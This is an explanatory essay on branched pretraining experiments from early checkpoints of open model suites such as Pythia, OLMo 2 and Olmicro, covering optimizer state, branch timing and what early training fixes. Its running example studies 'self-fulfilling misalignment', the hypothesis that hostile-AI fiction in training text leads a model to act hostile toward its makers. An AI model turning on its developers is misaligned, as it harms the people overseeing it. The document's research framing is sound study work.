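# Branching data experiments from early checkpoints of open language models

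## What a branched training run is and what it stands in for

A branched training run repeats part of a language model's training with altered data. A researcher restarts training from a checkpoint, a copy of the model that its developers saved partway through training, and changes the text the model reads from that point on. A second run restarts from the same checkpoint and keeps the original text. If the two models then behave differently, the change in the text is the likely reason. The method depends on developers publishing both the checkpoints and the training text, and most publish neither. Three suites that meet this requirement, at least in part, are Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI; OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI; and the models of the LLM360 project.

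The researcher usually wants to know how the model would have turned out if its training text had been different from the first step, which a branched run doesn't measure directly. Measuring it directly means training a whole model again, and Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, point out that a single research question often cannot justify the expense. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours for each of their from-scratch runs, and their models are small by current standards. A branched run serves as a stand-in that takes less compute, but it may not give nearly the same answer.

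Web text contains plenty of fiction in which an AI turns on its makers. A model trained on this text might pick up the idea that AIs behave this way, and then do so itself when a prompt identifies it as an AI. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment. The obvious test is to remove the stories from the training data and see whether the model changes, but the experimenter has to decide at what point in training to start removing them.

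### Pretraining and what a checkpoint holds

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to compute the prediction. Pretraining is the first and largest part of its training. The network receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the actual next token becomes a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. It produces a base model, which developers then refine in shorter stages, together called post-training, into something like a chat assistant.

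The nudging happens in steps, one batch of text per step. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained each model for 143,000 steps on batches of about 2.1 million tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in total. They fixed the order of the text, so anyone can look up what a model was trained on at step 70,000. They saved each model's weights before the first step, at ten points within the first 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps. Each saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and each model has 154.

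A checkpoint is enough to run the model. To resume its training as it would have gone, one needs three more things.

One is the optimizer state. At each step the training algorithm computes a gradient *g*, which gives, for every weight, how the prediction error would change if that weight moved slightly. Adam, the algorithm behind Pythia, does not act on *g* alone. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of past gradients (*m*) and one of their squares (*v*). Leaving out a correction that matters mainly in the first steps, the update is:

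*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η · *m* / (√*v* + ε)

Here *w* is the weight, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old values fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Restarting from the weights alone resets *m* and *v* to zero, so the next updates will differ from those in the original run. Saving *m* and *v* adds two numbers per weight, which makes the files much larger. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), part of the PyTorch documentation, warns that a resumable save is often two to three times as large as the model alone. Developers who publish only the weights therefore save a lot of disk space.

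The learning rate, η, sets how far each update moves the weights, and it follows a schedule. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained small models whose learning rate rose for 200 steps to a peak and then fell along a curve to a tenth of that peak at step 9,536. The same text moves the weights much further near the peak than near the end, so a resumed run has to continue the schedule from the step where the checkpoint was saved.

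The last item is the position in the data. If the data order is fixed, the step number is enough to find the position, as long as one can rebuild the order. That often depends on having the random seed the developers used to shuffle the text.

### The two runs, and where they start and stop

The branch point is the checkpoint where the intervened run leaves the original one. From there, the intervened run continues on altered data, while the control run continues on the original data with the same optimizer state and learning-rate schedule. The two runs share all earlier training, which is called the shared prefix. The developers' published run can sometimes serve as the control, as it did in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026).

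Two numbers describe the timing of a branched run, both measured as fractions of the full original run. The branch fraction *f* is how much of the original run comes before the branch point, and the horizon *h* is where the branched run stops. If a researcher branches a Pythia model at step 3,000 of 143,000 and trains to the end without the hostile-AI stories, then *f* = 3,000 / 143,000, or about 0.02, and *h* = 1. The altered data covers *h* − *f*, or about 98 percent of the full run. The control has to stop at the same *h* because a model's behaviour keeps changing as it trains, whatever the data.

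People report *f* much more readily than *h*, but *h* deserves equal care. An effect can be clear shortly after the text is added and gone by the end of the run, so Speck and Shepard changed a single row of a single batch and scored their models at many later steps. With a short horizon, even a very early branch examines only a short stretch of training and gives little evidence about a finished model. In *Rewriting History*, for example, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) restarted a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at step 2,000 and stopped at step 2,150, so nearly all of the original run lies beyond the horizon. The term "early branch" is best kept for runs that alter most of the training.

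The denominator of *f* also needs to be stated, because current models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected higher-quality text (midtraining), then 50 or 100 billion more to accustom the model to long documents. A branch at the end of the first stage has *f* = 1 if only that stage is counted, and about 0.97 if everything up to the finished base model is counted. The second convention is safer, since the later stages use data chosen to have a strong effect. Under that convention, some published designs have the following values of *f*.

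| Run | What changed | *f* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, filtered | AI-related text removed throughout | 0 | 1 |
| Speck and Shepard | one row of one batch | 0.02 | 1 |
| Biderman and colleagues, longer run | gendered pronouns | 0.79 | 1 |
| Tice and colleagues, midtraining | synthetic stories and articles about AI added | 0.91 | 1 |
| Biderman and colleagues, shorter run | gendered pronouns | 0.93 | 1 |
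| Banaei and colleagues | selected documents swapped in | 0.99 | 1 |
| Tice and colleagues, continued | synthetic stories and articles about AI added | 1 | 1.002 |

None of these runs combines an early branch with data that stays altered to the end.

### The effect wanted and the effect measured

Bordt and Pawelczyk define the effect of an experiment as the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it. This definition applies to any *f* and gives a different quantity for each. Let *Y* be the researcher's measurement at horizon *h*, such as how often the model picks the hostile option in a set of test scenarios. Nadkarni and colleagues noticed that training spread over many chips does not repeat exactly, even from the same start on the same data, so *Y* should be an average over repeated runs.

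The from-scratch effect is

*E*(0, *h*) = *Y*(altered from the first step) − *Y*(original throughout)

and the branched effect is

*E*(*f*, *h*) = *Y*(original up to *f*, altered after) − *Y*(original throughout).

In a hypothetical example, the original model picks the hostile option 40 percent of the time, a model that never read the stories picks it 30 percent of the time, and a model trained without them only after the branch point picks it 33 percent of the time. The from-scratch effect is −10 points and the branched effect is −7, so the branched run underestimates the size of the from-scratch effect by 3 points.

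Subtract one definition from the other and the original model drops out:

*E*(*f*, *h*) − *E*(0, *h*) = *Y*(original up to *f*, altered after) − *Y*(altered from the first step).

The error to control is therefore the difference between two altered models, one of which spent the first part of its training on the original text. A better control run makes the estimate of the branched effect more precise but does not change this difference. A researcher could repeat both branches fifty times, get a narrow error bar around −7, and still be off by 3 points.

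If the branched run stops before the end of training, while the question is about the finished model, a second error joins the first:

*E*(*f*, *h*) − *E*(0, 1) = [*E*(*f*, *h*) − *E*(0, *h*)] + [*E*(0, *h*) − *E*(0, 1)].

The first bracket comes from branching late and the second from stopping early. If they have opposite signs, they offset each other, and a branched result may be close to the truth by luck.

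One reason to expect the first bracket to differ from zero is residual exposure, the text meant for removal that the model has already read. Suppose the hostile-AI stories make up 1 percent of a 300-billion-token corpus, or 3 billion tokens, and are spread evenly through it. At *f* = 0.02, the model has read 60 million of those tokens, or ten thousand stories at 6,000 tokens each. That many stories may not be negligible, even though they are only 2 percent of the total.

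The effect of a text also depends on when it appears in training. Early text acts on different weights at a different learning rate, and it changes the network that all later text will train. Many standard methods for estimating the influence of training data leave out timing because they treat the order of the data as irrelevant. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, 2024) defines the influence of an example as the effect of removing it from one particular step, given the exact sequence of data around it. By that definition, the same story has a different influence at step 500 than at step 100,000, and a branched effect includes only the influences that fall after the branch point. Experiments are needed to determine how much the missing earlier influences matter.

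### The same stories under three designs

**Training from scratch (*f* = 0).** The researcher filters the stories out of the whole corpus and trains a new model. This tests whether a model that never read them ends up behaving differently, which is how most people would first put the question. Tice and colleagues filtered more broadly, removing general discussion of AI as well as material about evil machines. This design cannot show whether the early stories or the late ones caused a difference in behavior, and film reviews or forum arguments about hostile AI may slip past the filter.

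In an early branch (small *f*, *h* near 1), the researcher withholds most of the stories from a model that has already trained on some. If the intervened model turns out less hostile than the control, the later stories contribute to hostility, whatever the earlier ones did. If the two models don't differ, the stories may never have mattered, or the first ten thousand may have been enough, and the branched run alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. This problem is milder when the intervention adds text. If a researcher mixes in new stories about trustworthy AI from *f* = 0.02, there is no residual exposure, and the model only gets 2 percent less than the full dose and starts on it slightly late.

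**Continued pretraining** starts from a finished model (*f* = 1), which has already read all 3 billion tokens of the stories, so none can be removed. The researcher can train it further on text without such stories to see whether the hostility fades, or add stories about well-behaved AI to see whether they displace it. Both experiments test a remedy. They don't show whether the model would have become hostile without the stories, since a disposition that is easy to prevent could be hard to undo, or the reverse.

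The control is also harder to set up at *f* = 1, because the original data has run out and the experimenter must choose what to train the control on. The original schedule has usually run out too. Banaei and colleagues describe how OLMo 2's learning rate falls to zero by the end of midtraining, so further training needs a new schedule. Late branches, around *f* = 0.9, still have an original run to follow, but because of the data the model has already trained on, they are much closer to continued pretraining than to training from scratch.

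These differences are not very clear from the names used in the literature. Bordt and Pawelczyk use "continual pretraining experiments" for interventions on intermediate checkpoints generally, which would cover both *f* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.98, so stating *f* avoids confusion.

### Where the idea came from

Biderman and colleagues built Pythia for research on how models change during training. In one demonstration, they retrained the last part of a run with masculine pronouns in the data changed to feminine ones. Based on this, they proposed "counterfactual interventions and retrainability of portions of our models" as a tool for studying training data. Two years later, Nadkarni and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure. They choose test items that show a behaviour, find the training documents that might have caused it, alter those documents, and retrain from the checkpoint just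 before them.

Branched runs were standing in for full training runs from the start. Biderman and colleagues introduced their pronoun experiment by asking how the models would differ if they had trained on a corpus with different properties. Taken literally, that question is about *f* = 0, where the model trains on the changed corpus from the beginning, but they tested it with branches at *f* = 0.79 and *f* = 0.93. Nadkarni and colleagues asked a narrower question, what a model learns between one checkpoint and the next, which a branched run tests directly.

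## Choosing a model suite and its earliest usable checkpoint

A researcher can branch only from a checkpoint for which the developers published enough to resume training, so the choice of model suite limits how early the branch can start. Nadkarni and colleagues needed the optimizer state, the data order, and a full specification of the training procedure.

### What the developers have to publish

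A model's training text is easier to get than the order in which the model saw it. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a public collection of English writing. Anyone can tokenize the Pile again, but the text may end up in a different order. EleutherAI therefore offers the text already tokenized and shuffled, with a tool that shows the contents of any batch. It recommends these files over a fresh tokenization because they preserve the original order, according to a copy of its Pythia guide that ecosyste.ms made in March 2025.

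The files also prevent overcounting. The Pile contains 334 billion tokens, but the standard Pythia models were trained on only 300 billion, so Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to count with the supplied data loader. Counting hostile-AI stories in the whole Pile would overstate the number a model was trained on by about 11 percent.

It is easy to change the training settings by accident. Each Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences, so a researcher with fewer GPUs than EleutherAI had must add up gradients over several smaller batches to match it. The training code can also become outdated. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has marked *OLMo*, the code it used for the smaller OLMo 2 models, as out of date and inactive, and in October 2026 it introduced a redesigned training system called Olmo-core 3. A branch of OLMo 2 1B should still run on the old code, because a different trainer could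 change the run in ways unrelated to the text.

### What Pythia and OLMo offer

Pythia's eight original sizes were all trained on the same batches in the same order, and EleutherAI later added two smaller ones. OLMo is a series of separate releases. Both OLMo experiments described so far used OLMo 2. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* lists four OLMo 2 models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The newest release is Olmicro, from November 30, 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents its five small models as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation.

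| | Pythia | OLMo 2 | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | ten, from 14M to 12B | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B |
| Tokens, all stages | 0.3 trillion | 1B: 4.05 trillion; 7B: 3.95 trillion | 0.62 to 5.27 trillion |
| First checkpoints | steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then 1,000 | 1B: steps 0 and 10,000; 7B: step 1,000 | step 1,000 |
| Spacing after that | 1,000 steps | 1B: 10,000 steps in early training; 7B: 1,000 | 1,000 steps, or 5,000 in the last stage of the four smaller models |
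| Optimizer states | 1B: all 154 checkpoints; other sizes uneven | 7B: at least steps 2,000 and 3,000; 1B: at least the end of pretraining | confirm before use |
| Data order | shuffled files to download | rebuilt from data files, settings and seed | training data and code published |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | confirm before use |

Apache 2.0 lets anyone modify and republish the models, so a researcher can share the branched checkpoints. For Olmicro, Ai2 mentions resuming training runs as one use of the 1,707 published checkpoints. Resuming a run would require optimizer states, but a researcher may want to find those files before planning around them.

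The table omits LLM360. EleutherAI counts two LLM360 models, Amber and K2-65B, among the projects that Pythia inspired. Anyone considering them should first check for optimizer files from an early step and a way to rebuild the data order, since a suite can include many checkpoints and still lack one or the other.

### From steps to tokens to *f*

Step numbers from different suites aren't comparable, because batch sizes and run lengths differ. If each step reads *B* tokens and the whole run, with all its stages, reads *N*, then a checkpoint at step *s* has

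*f* = *s* · *B* / *N*

For Pythia, *B* is 2,097,152 and *N* is 299.9 billion, so step 1,000 comes after 2.1 billion tokens, at *f* = 0.007.

The names of OLMo 2's final pretraining checkpoints include the step and token counts, so a researcher can calculate the batch size from them. The 1B model reached step 1,907,359 after 4,001 billion tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens per step, the same as Pythia. The 7B model reached step 928,646 after 3,896 billion tokens, or about 4.2 million per step. Midtraining adds 50 billion tokens to each. The checkpoint names for Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* include only the stage and step, so a researcher has to get the batch size from the training settings.

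| Checkpoint | Tokens read | *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, step 512 | 1.1 billion | 0.36% |
| Pythia, step 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.70% |
| OLMo 2 1B, step 1,000 (rerun only) | 2.1 billion | 0.05% |
| OLMo 2 1B, step 10,000 | 21 billion | 0.52% |
| OLMo 2 7B, step 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 0.11% |
| OLMo 2 7B, step 2,000 | 8.4 billion | 0.21% |

A checkpoint with a small *f* can still have had a lot of residual exposure. Suppose again that hostile-AI stories make up 1 percent of the text and average 6,000 tokens. A Pythia model at step 1,000 has trained on about 3,500 of them. OLMo 2 1B at step 10,000 has a slightly lower *f* but has trained on about 35,000, because its full run is more than thirteen times as long. If a few thousand stories are enough to form the disposition, the lower *f* doesn't show that the OLMo checkpoint is free of it. It's best to report the token count next to *f*.

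The later stages can matter more for small models. Every Olmicro model gets 100 billion tokens of midtraining and another 100 billion of long-document training, whatever its size. The 275M model is pretrained on only 423 billion tokens, so its pretraining ends at *f* = 0.68, compared with *f* = 0.96 for the 2.7B model.

Ai2 made the released OLMo 2 7B model by running midtraining three times, with the data in a different order each time, and averaging the resulting weights. A researcher who wants to compare a branched run with that model at *h* = 1 would have to do the same for the branch. The 1B model doesn't require this, because Ai2 released the result of a single midtraining run.

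### The earliest checkpoint that will resume

The first checkpoint on the list may be impossible to continue from, because continuing from any checkpoint after step 0 requires the saved optimizer state. Step 0 always works because Adam's running averages start at zero, but a run from step 0 is training from scratch.

In the 2025 copy of its Pythia guide, EleutherAI offered optimizer states for download only at the final step, the least useful one for an early branch, and asked researchers to email for the rest. It has since published the full raw training files for one model size. *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* contains Adam's averages and the training configuration for all 154 saved steps. These files are in a separate repository from the converted weights that most people download, so it is easy to download a checkpoint that can run the model but can't resume its training.

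Coverage for the other sizes is patchier. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* (2026), an independent guide to the suite, reports that many optimizer files are now available, but that their naming and coverage are inconsistent. Some saved states also include the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generators. According to the guide, exact continuation is unproven until someone replays a single step and gets the same loss and resulting state.

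A more practical test is a longer replay that trains from step 1,000 to step 2,000 on the original text and compares the result with the published step-2,000 checkpoint. Even identical reruns differ a little, and running the replay twice shows by how much. If both replays are much further from the published checkpoint than from each other, the restart is probably faulty, perhaps because some state is missing or the data order has shifted.

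The evidence for the 7B model of OLMo 2 is better. Nadkarni and colleagues resumed it from steps 2,000 and 3,000 with the original optimizer state, learning rate and schedule. Banaei and colleagues did the same with the 1B model, but from the end of pretraining, after 4 trillion tokens, so their success doesn't show whether that model's early states are available.

Warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs to its peak, can also cause problems. A checkpoint from this phase is usable if the training code restores its place in the schedule. If the code restarts the schedule, the control run begins warm-up again and no longer follows the original. The training settings include the length of the warm-up, which can extend past the first regular checkpoint. For instance, if a run of Pythia's length warmed up over its first 1 percent, warm-up would last until step 1,430, after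 the step-1,000 checkpoint.

If checkpoints are too far apart, there may be none at the step where an experiment needs to branch. Ai2 says in its repository that OLMo 2 checkpoints are available at least every 1,000 steps, but the early ones for the 1B model on Hugging Face seem to be 10,000 steps apart. Nadkarni and colleagues wanted to study facts as models first learn them. For the 1B model, they counted a fact as learned once the model got it right and kept getting it right until step 10,000. At least 80 percent of these facts were in place by step 4,000, or *f* = 0.002, so a branch at step 10,000 would have missed nearly all the learning they wanted to study.

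### Retraining the start of a run

To fill the gap, Nadkarni and colleagues retrained OLMo 2 1B from the beginning for 10,000 steps, using the original text in the original order, and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. This covers about half a percent of the full run and yields twenty checkpoints, the first after a billion tokens.

Ai2 has published its own rerun, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, which starts from the official step-0 weights and provides a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000, or *f* = 0.02. Ai2 warns that these checkpoints are not identical to those from the original run. The original release also has checkpoints at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so comparing the two runs at the last three of these steps shows how far the rerun has drifted. The rerun checkpoints appear to be meant for running and examining the models, so a researcher should check for optimizer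 states before trying to train from them.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) reran the first 10,000 steps of Pythia's 160M model and released the checkpoints as *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*. They were studying a period in which the model does worse than chance at working out which person a sentence refers to, and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart were too far apart to show it in detail. They saved every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000 and every 200 after that. Performance was lowest at step 2,850. With the original release, an experimenter who wanted to branch just before that point would have had to start from step 2,000.

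Dahiya and Blondin reran the same recipe with a different random seed, and streamed the text instead of loading EleutherAI's shuffled files. At step 1,000, their model's prediction error on held-out text differed from the original's by 0.287. If they measured the error in nats, the usual unit, one model gave the correct next token about a third more probability than the other, on a geometric average. From step 2,000 on, the difference never exceeded 0.056, or about 6 percent. Since two runs of the same recipe can differ this much at step 1,000, I would be wary of reading much into a small difference measured that early.

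An experiment that branches from a rerun has to take its control from the same rerun. The published later checkpoints belong to a different run, so comparing the branch with them would mix the effect of the altered text with the drift between the two runs. Retraining also solves the problem of missing optimizer states. The first 1,000 steps of a Pythia model are 0.7 percent of its training, and a researcher who repeats them can save everything a branch needs.

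### What the older models can still test

Pythia has the most complete set of early checkpoints, but its models are weak. Ai2 reports that the largest one scores around chance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and accepts at most 2,048 tokens of text at a time. If a researcher gave Pythia long scenarios with a hostile option and a harmless one, the intervened and control models might both answer almost at random, so finding no difference between them would not show that the stories had no effect.

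Researchers can still use simpler measurements, such as giving the model the opening of a sentence about an AI and comparing the probabilities of a hostile and a harmless ending. Pythia also remains well suited to studying memorization and word associations, as in the pronoun experiment. Some effects appear only in its larger models and later in training. Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy did not correlate with how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text until after step 65,000, and then mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. The effect would therefore not appear in a branch of the 160M model or in a branch of the 12B model that stopped at step 50,000.

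For questions about AI, the age of the training text matters as much as the strength of the model. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so what it learned about AI comes from older fiction and commentary. OLMo 2's training text runs to December 2023 and can include a year of people describing their use of chatbots. A finding that hostile-AI stories shape Pythia's behavior may not hold for a model trained on plenty of other text about AI.

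OLMo 2 also has a published post-training recipe. Banaei and colleagues applied it to both their altered model and their control, and 89 percent of the average effect of reading a document remained. Testing whether a disposition from pretraining persists in a chat assistant requires a suite that allows post-training. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* warns that the model has had no post-training and won't respond as ChatGPT does.

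OLMo 2 1B has newer training text and better scores, but continuing it from step 10,000 to the end means training on about 4 trillion tokens, against 0.3 trillion for Pythia-1B. Olmicro may be the better compromise. Pretraining its 275M model takes about a day on a single machine with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, and Ai2 reports that even this model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. With a run that short, a researcher could also train a model from scratch and check the branch against it.

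Olmicro has drawbacks for this work. Four-fifths of its layers are recurrent, meaning they carry a running summary of the text forward, whereas Pythia and OLMo 2 use attention in every layer. A result from Olmicro might therefore depend on its design. Its larger models were also trained on more text than its smaller ones, so if an effect grows from the 275M model to the 2.7B model, the extra parameters, the extra text or both could be the cause.

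Pythia separates the two better, though not perfectly. According to the independent guide, the 6.9B and 12B models started from different initial weights from the rest. EleutherAI has released nine more runs with other random seeds for each of the five sizes up to 410M, and its *pile preshuffled seeds* supplies index files for reconstructing the data order. Researchers who can get or recreate the optimizer states can repeat a branched experiment on several independent runs to see whether the effect depends on the choice of run.

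Two of the extra 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in prediction error. Until late February 2026, the default 14M and 31M downloads were models trained on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed, while the runs with other seeds used the standard Pile. An older comparison between the default models and the other seeds may therefore reflect the difference in training text as well as the seed. Recording the exact version of every downloaded file guards against such mix-ups.

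## What early training settles before the branch

The training before a branch point may already have fixed the trait an experimenter wants to change. If a model learns what AI characters are like within the first few billion tokens, withholding hostile-AI stories after that will have little effect, even if withholding them from the start would have had a large one. Much of the evidence on how early training fixes traits comes from small image networks, which need little enough compute to train many times, and only part of it applies to language models.

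### Copying a half-trained network

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked how early the outcome of training stops depending on chance. Their test has five steps:

1. Train a network to step *k* and make two copies.
2. Train both copies to the end on the same data, but in different random orders and with different random alterations to the images.
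3. Blend the two finished sets of weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂, in 30 proportions, and measure the error rate of each blend.
4. Take the highest error among the blends and subtract the average error of the two finished networks. The result is called the barrier.
5. Repeat with a later *k* until the barrier falls below 2 percentage points.

In symbols, where α is the share of the first network in the blend:

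barrier = max over α of Err(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂) − ½[Err(*W*₁) + Err(*W*₂)]

Two equally accurate networks can store what they have learned in such different weights that a blend of their weights is useless. If every blend works, the copies have ended in the same region of possible weights, and the order of the data after step *k* did not affect which region.

A small network for handwritten digits passed even when copied at the start of training. The others failed badly at *k* = 0, where the worst blends did no better than random guessing. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, VGG-16 passed when copied at 1.5 percent of training or later, and ResNet-20 at 3 percent or later. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, Inception-v3 passed from 16 percent and ResNet-50 from 20 percent. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could have explained the trend by itself. Frankle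 and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by training every pair of copies for a full-length run with the learning-rate schedule restarted, and the barriers were the same.

I think the test is mostly useful for judging noise in a branched run. Before the threshold, small random differences can send the intervened run and the control to different regions, so the experimenter may need more repeats to separate the effect of the text from chance. After the threshold, the two runs should be easier to compare.

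Two models trained on the same text with different random seeds can behave much alike even if they end in different regions, so the threshold is not the point at which the prefix has fixed the model's behavior. A model trained on altered text from the first step would probably end in a different region from any branch, but so would a model trained on the original text with a new seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the extra Pythia seeds, found that average test scores were consistent across seeds, apart from the two 410M runs with jumps in prediction error. Individual answers varied more. Agreement between finished models with different seeds was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

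Two networks joined by a flat path can still differ on individual examples, and training may not have finished settling. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the test on image networks and also measures curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends around a set of weights. Barriers in curvature persist at values of *k* where the barriers in loss have disappeared.

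### Versions of the test for language models

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the randomness from the test by training both copies on the same data in the same order and nudging the weights of one copy once. In a ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start sent the copies to different regions. The same nudges had much less effect half a percent of the way through training. The direction of a nudge mattered more later in training, so Kwok and colleagues caution that results based on random data order may not hold for other kinds of disturbance. An altered corpus is one such disturbance, since it can push the weights in the same direction for thousands of steps.

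In the closest recent experiment on language-model pretraining, Speck and Shepard changed a single row of data 2 percent of the way through a run. They blended each finished model with a twin trained identically except for that row. The average barrier was 0.15 nats, or 3 percent of the 4.9 nats between models with different seeds. The twins' weights, however, were 44 percent as far apart as those of models with different seeds. This distance was about the same whether the row contained fluent prose or random characters, so a large shift in the weights is little evidence of what a model has learned from a text.

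An older experiment changed much more of the data. *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) took copies of one partly trained language model, continued training each on a different kind of text, and then averaged their weights. Without a shared phase, the averaged model was useless. Its perplexity was in the thousands, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among thousands of equally likely tokens. Averaging worked best when the shared phase took 60 to 70 percent of the training. At 50 percent, the averaged models still beat an ordinary model in the three larger sizes tested. Evidently, copies that branch halfway through training can be trained on quite different text and still have weights that average well.

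Finding a threshold like ResNet-20's 3 percent for language-model pretraining would require reordering the data after a series of branch points, and none of these experiments does that. The image results range from 1.5 to 20 percent of training, which would be steps 2,100 to 28,600 of a Pythia run, too wide a range for choosing a branch point. An experimenter can get a rough answer for their own branch by interpolating between the weights of the finished intervened and control models, then comparing the barrier between them with the barrier between two repeats of the control.

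### Early data that later training did not undo

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a childhood cataract by training an image network on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures for a number of epochs (passes through the training set), then on sharp pictures for another 160. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on sharp pictures, and its error rate was up to three times as high. When they instead blurred the pictures for 40 epochs at different points in training, the damage was greatest around epoch 30, and blurring late in training did little or no damage.

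This is like comparing a branch with a from-scratch run. The blurred pictures correspond to the original data, the sharp ones to the altered data, and the remaining gap to the error from branching late. The network even had an advantage that a branched language model lacks, because it trained on the sharp pictures for a full 160 epochs however late it switched.

The damage depended heavily on the kind of change. Turning the pictures upside down or scrambling the labels early in training left no lasting damage. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the pictures. Achille and colleagues suggest this is because the network wrongly learns from blurred pictures that the world has no fine detail, whereas it learns nothing from noise.

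Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that early training can do lasting harm even when nothing is wrong with the data. They trained one network to convergence on a random half of an image dataset, then continued on the full dataset. They trained another on the full dataset from the start. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the first did worse on new ones. With 18-layer networks and the Adam optimizer, the first reached 74.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.0 percent for the second. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 35.0 and 41.4 percent. The difference almost vanished on images of house numbers.

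Stopping the first phase early didn't solve the problem, since even a few epochs on the half set did damage. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting over, apparently because the network had to forget the first phase. Ash and Adams propose shrinking all the weights toward zero and adding a little noise before continuing. That would defeat the purpose of a branched run, which has to continue the original run exactly.

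### How far the image results carry over

The warm-start result probably carries over least. The network in that experiment trained repeatedly on the same small set of pictures before it was shown any others, whereas a standard Pythia model trains on nearly all its text only once, so it hasn't had the chance to overfit a subset by the time of an early branch. Even some repetition seems harmless at this scale. Biderman and colleagues trained a second set of Pythia models for about one and a half passes through a version of the Pile without near-duplicates, and found no evidence that the second pass hurt their test scores. The warm-start result applies more to an intervention that repeats a few hundred documents many times.

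Critical periods are harder to dismiss because they appeared in several kinds of network, with both Adam and simpler training algorithms, and with a constant learning rate. But the blur affected every picture and removed the fine detail that everything else depends on. Hostile-AI stories are a small part of the text and share the spelling, grammar and vocabulary of ordinary fiction, so they are more like the upside-down pictures, which did no lasting harm. Changing the language or formatting of the corpus would be closer to the blur.

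Two studies tested how the choice or order of training data affects language models, though neither looked at dispositions. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares Pythia models trained on randomly ordered text with others trained on text in one of three linguistic orderings. All of them went through the same sequence of phases, and the ordering mainly changed how long they spent in each. Differences in training stability were smaller in the larger models. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tests small models trained on artificial languages of nested brackets before any human language. In 154M-parameter models, the same settings usually helped in some runs and hurt in others, and only one setup brought a consistent improvement. Unusual early data can clearly affect later learning, but a single pair of runs could easily give the wrong direction for the effect.

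### When Pythia and OLMo acquire their abilities

Models learn grammar first. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that checkpoints gave to correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". In Pythia models, the correct form became more likely by about 100 million tokens. Its advantage leveled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, or 0.3 to 3 percent of training, when it was at least 30 times as likely as the incorrect form. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, the advantage leveled off between 10 and 100 billion tokens, or about 0.2 to 1.7 percent of training.

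Word meanings settled much later, after 100 billion tokens in Pythia and around 2 trillion in OLMo 3, both about a third of the way through the run. Settling is measured by how similar a word's internal representation is to the one in the final model. This similarity has to reach its maximum at the end whatever the model learns, so it shows when representations stop changing, and a model may well use a word sensibly before then.

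Some social associations form as early as grammar. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models learned gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000 and developed a strong preference for male words at about the same time. Most of the improvement on the other tests came after step 1,000. The models' answers also kept changing. Agreement between a model's answers and its final ones was about 0.5 at step 1,000, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and began to rise only around step 10,000.

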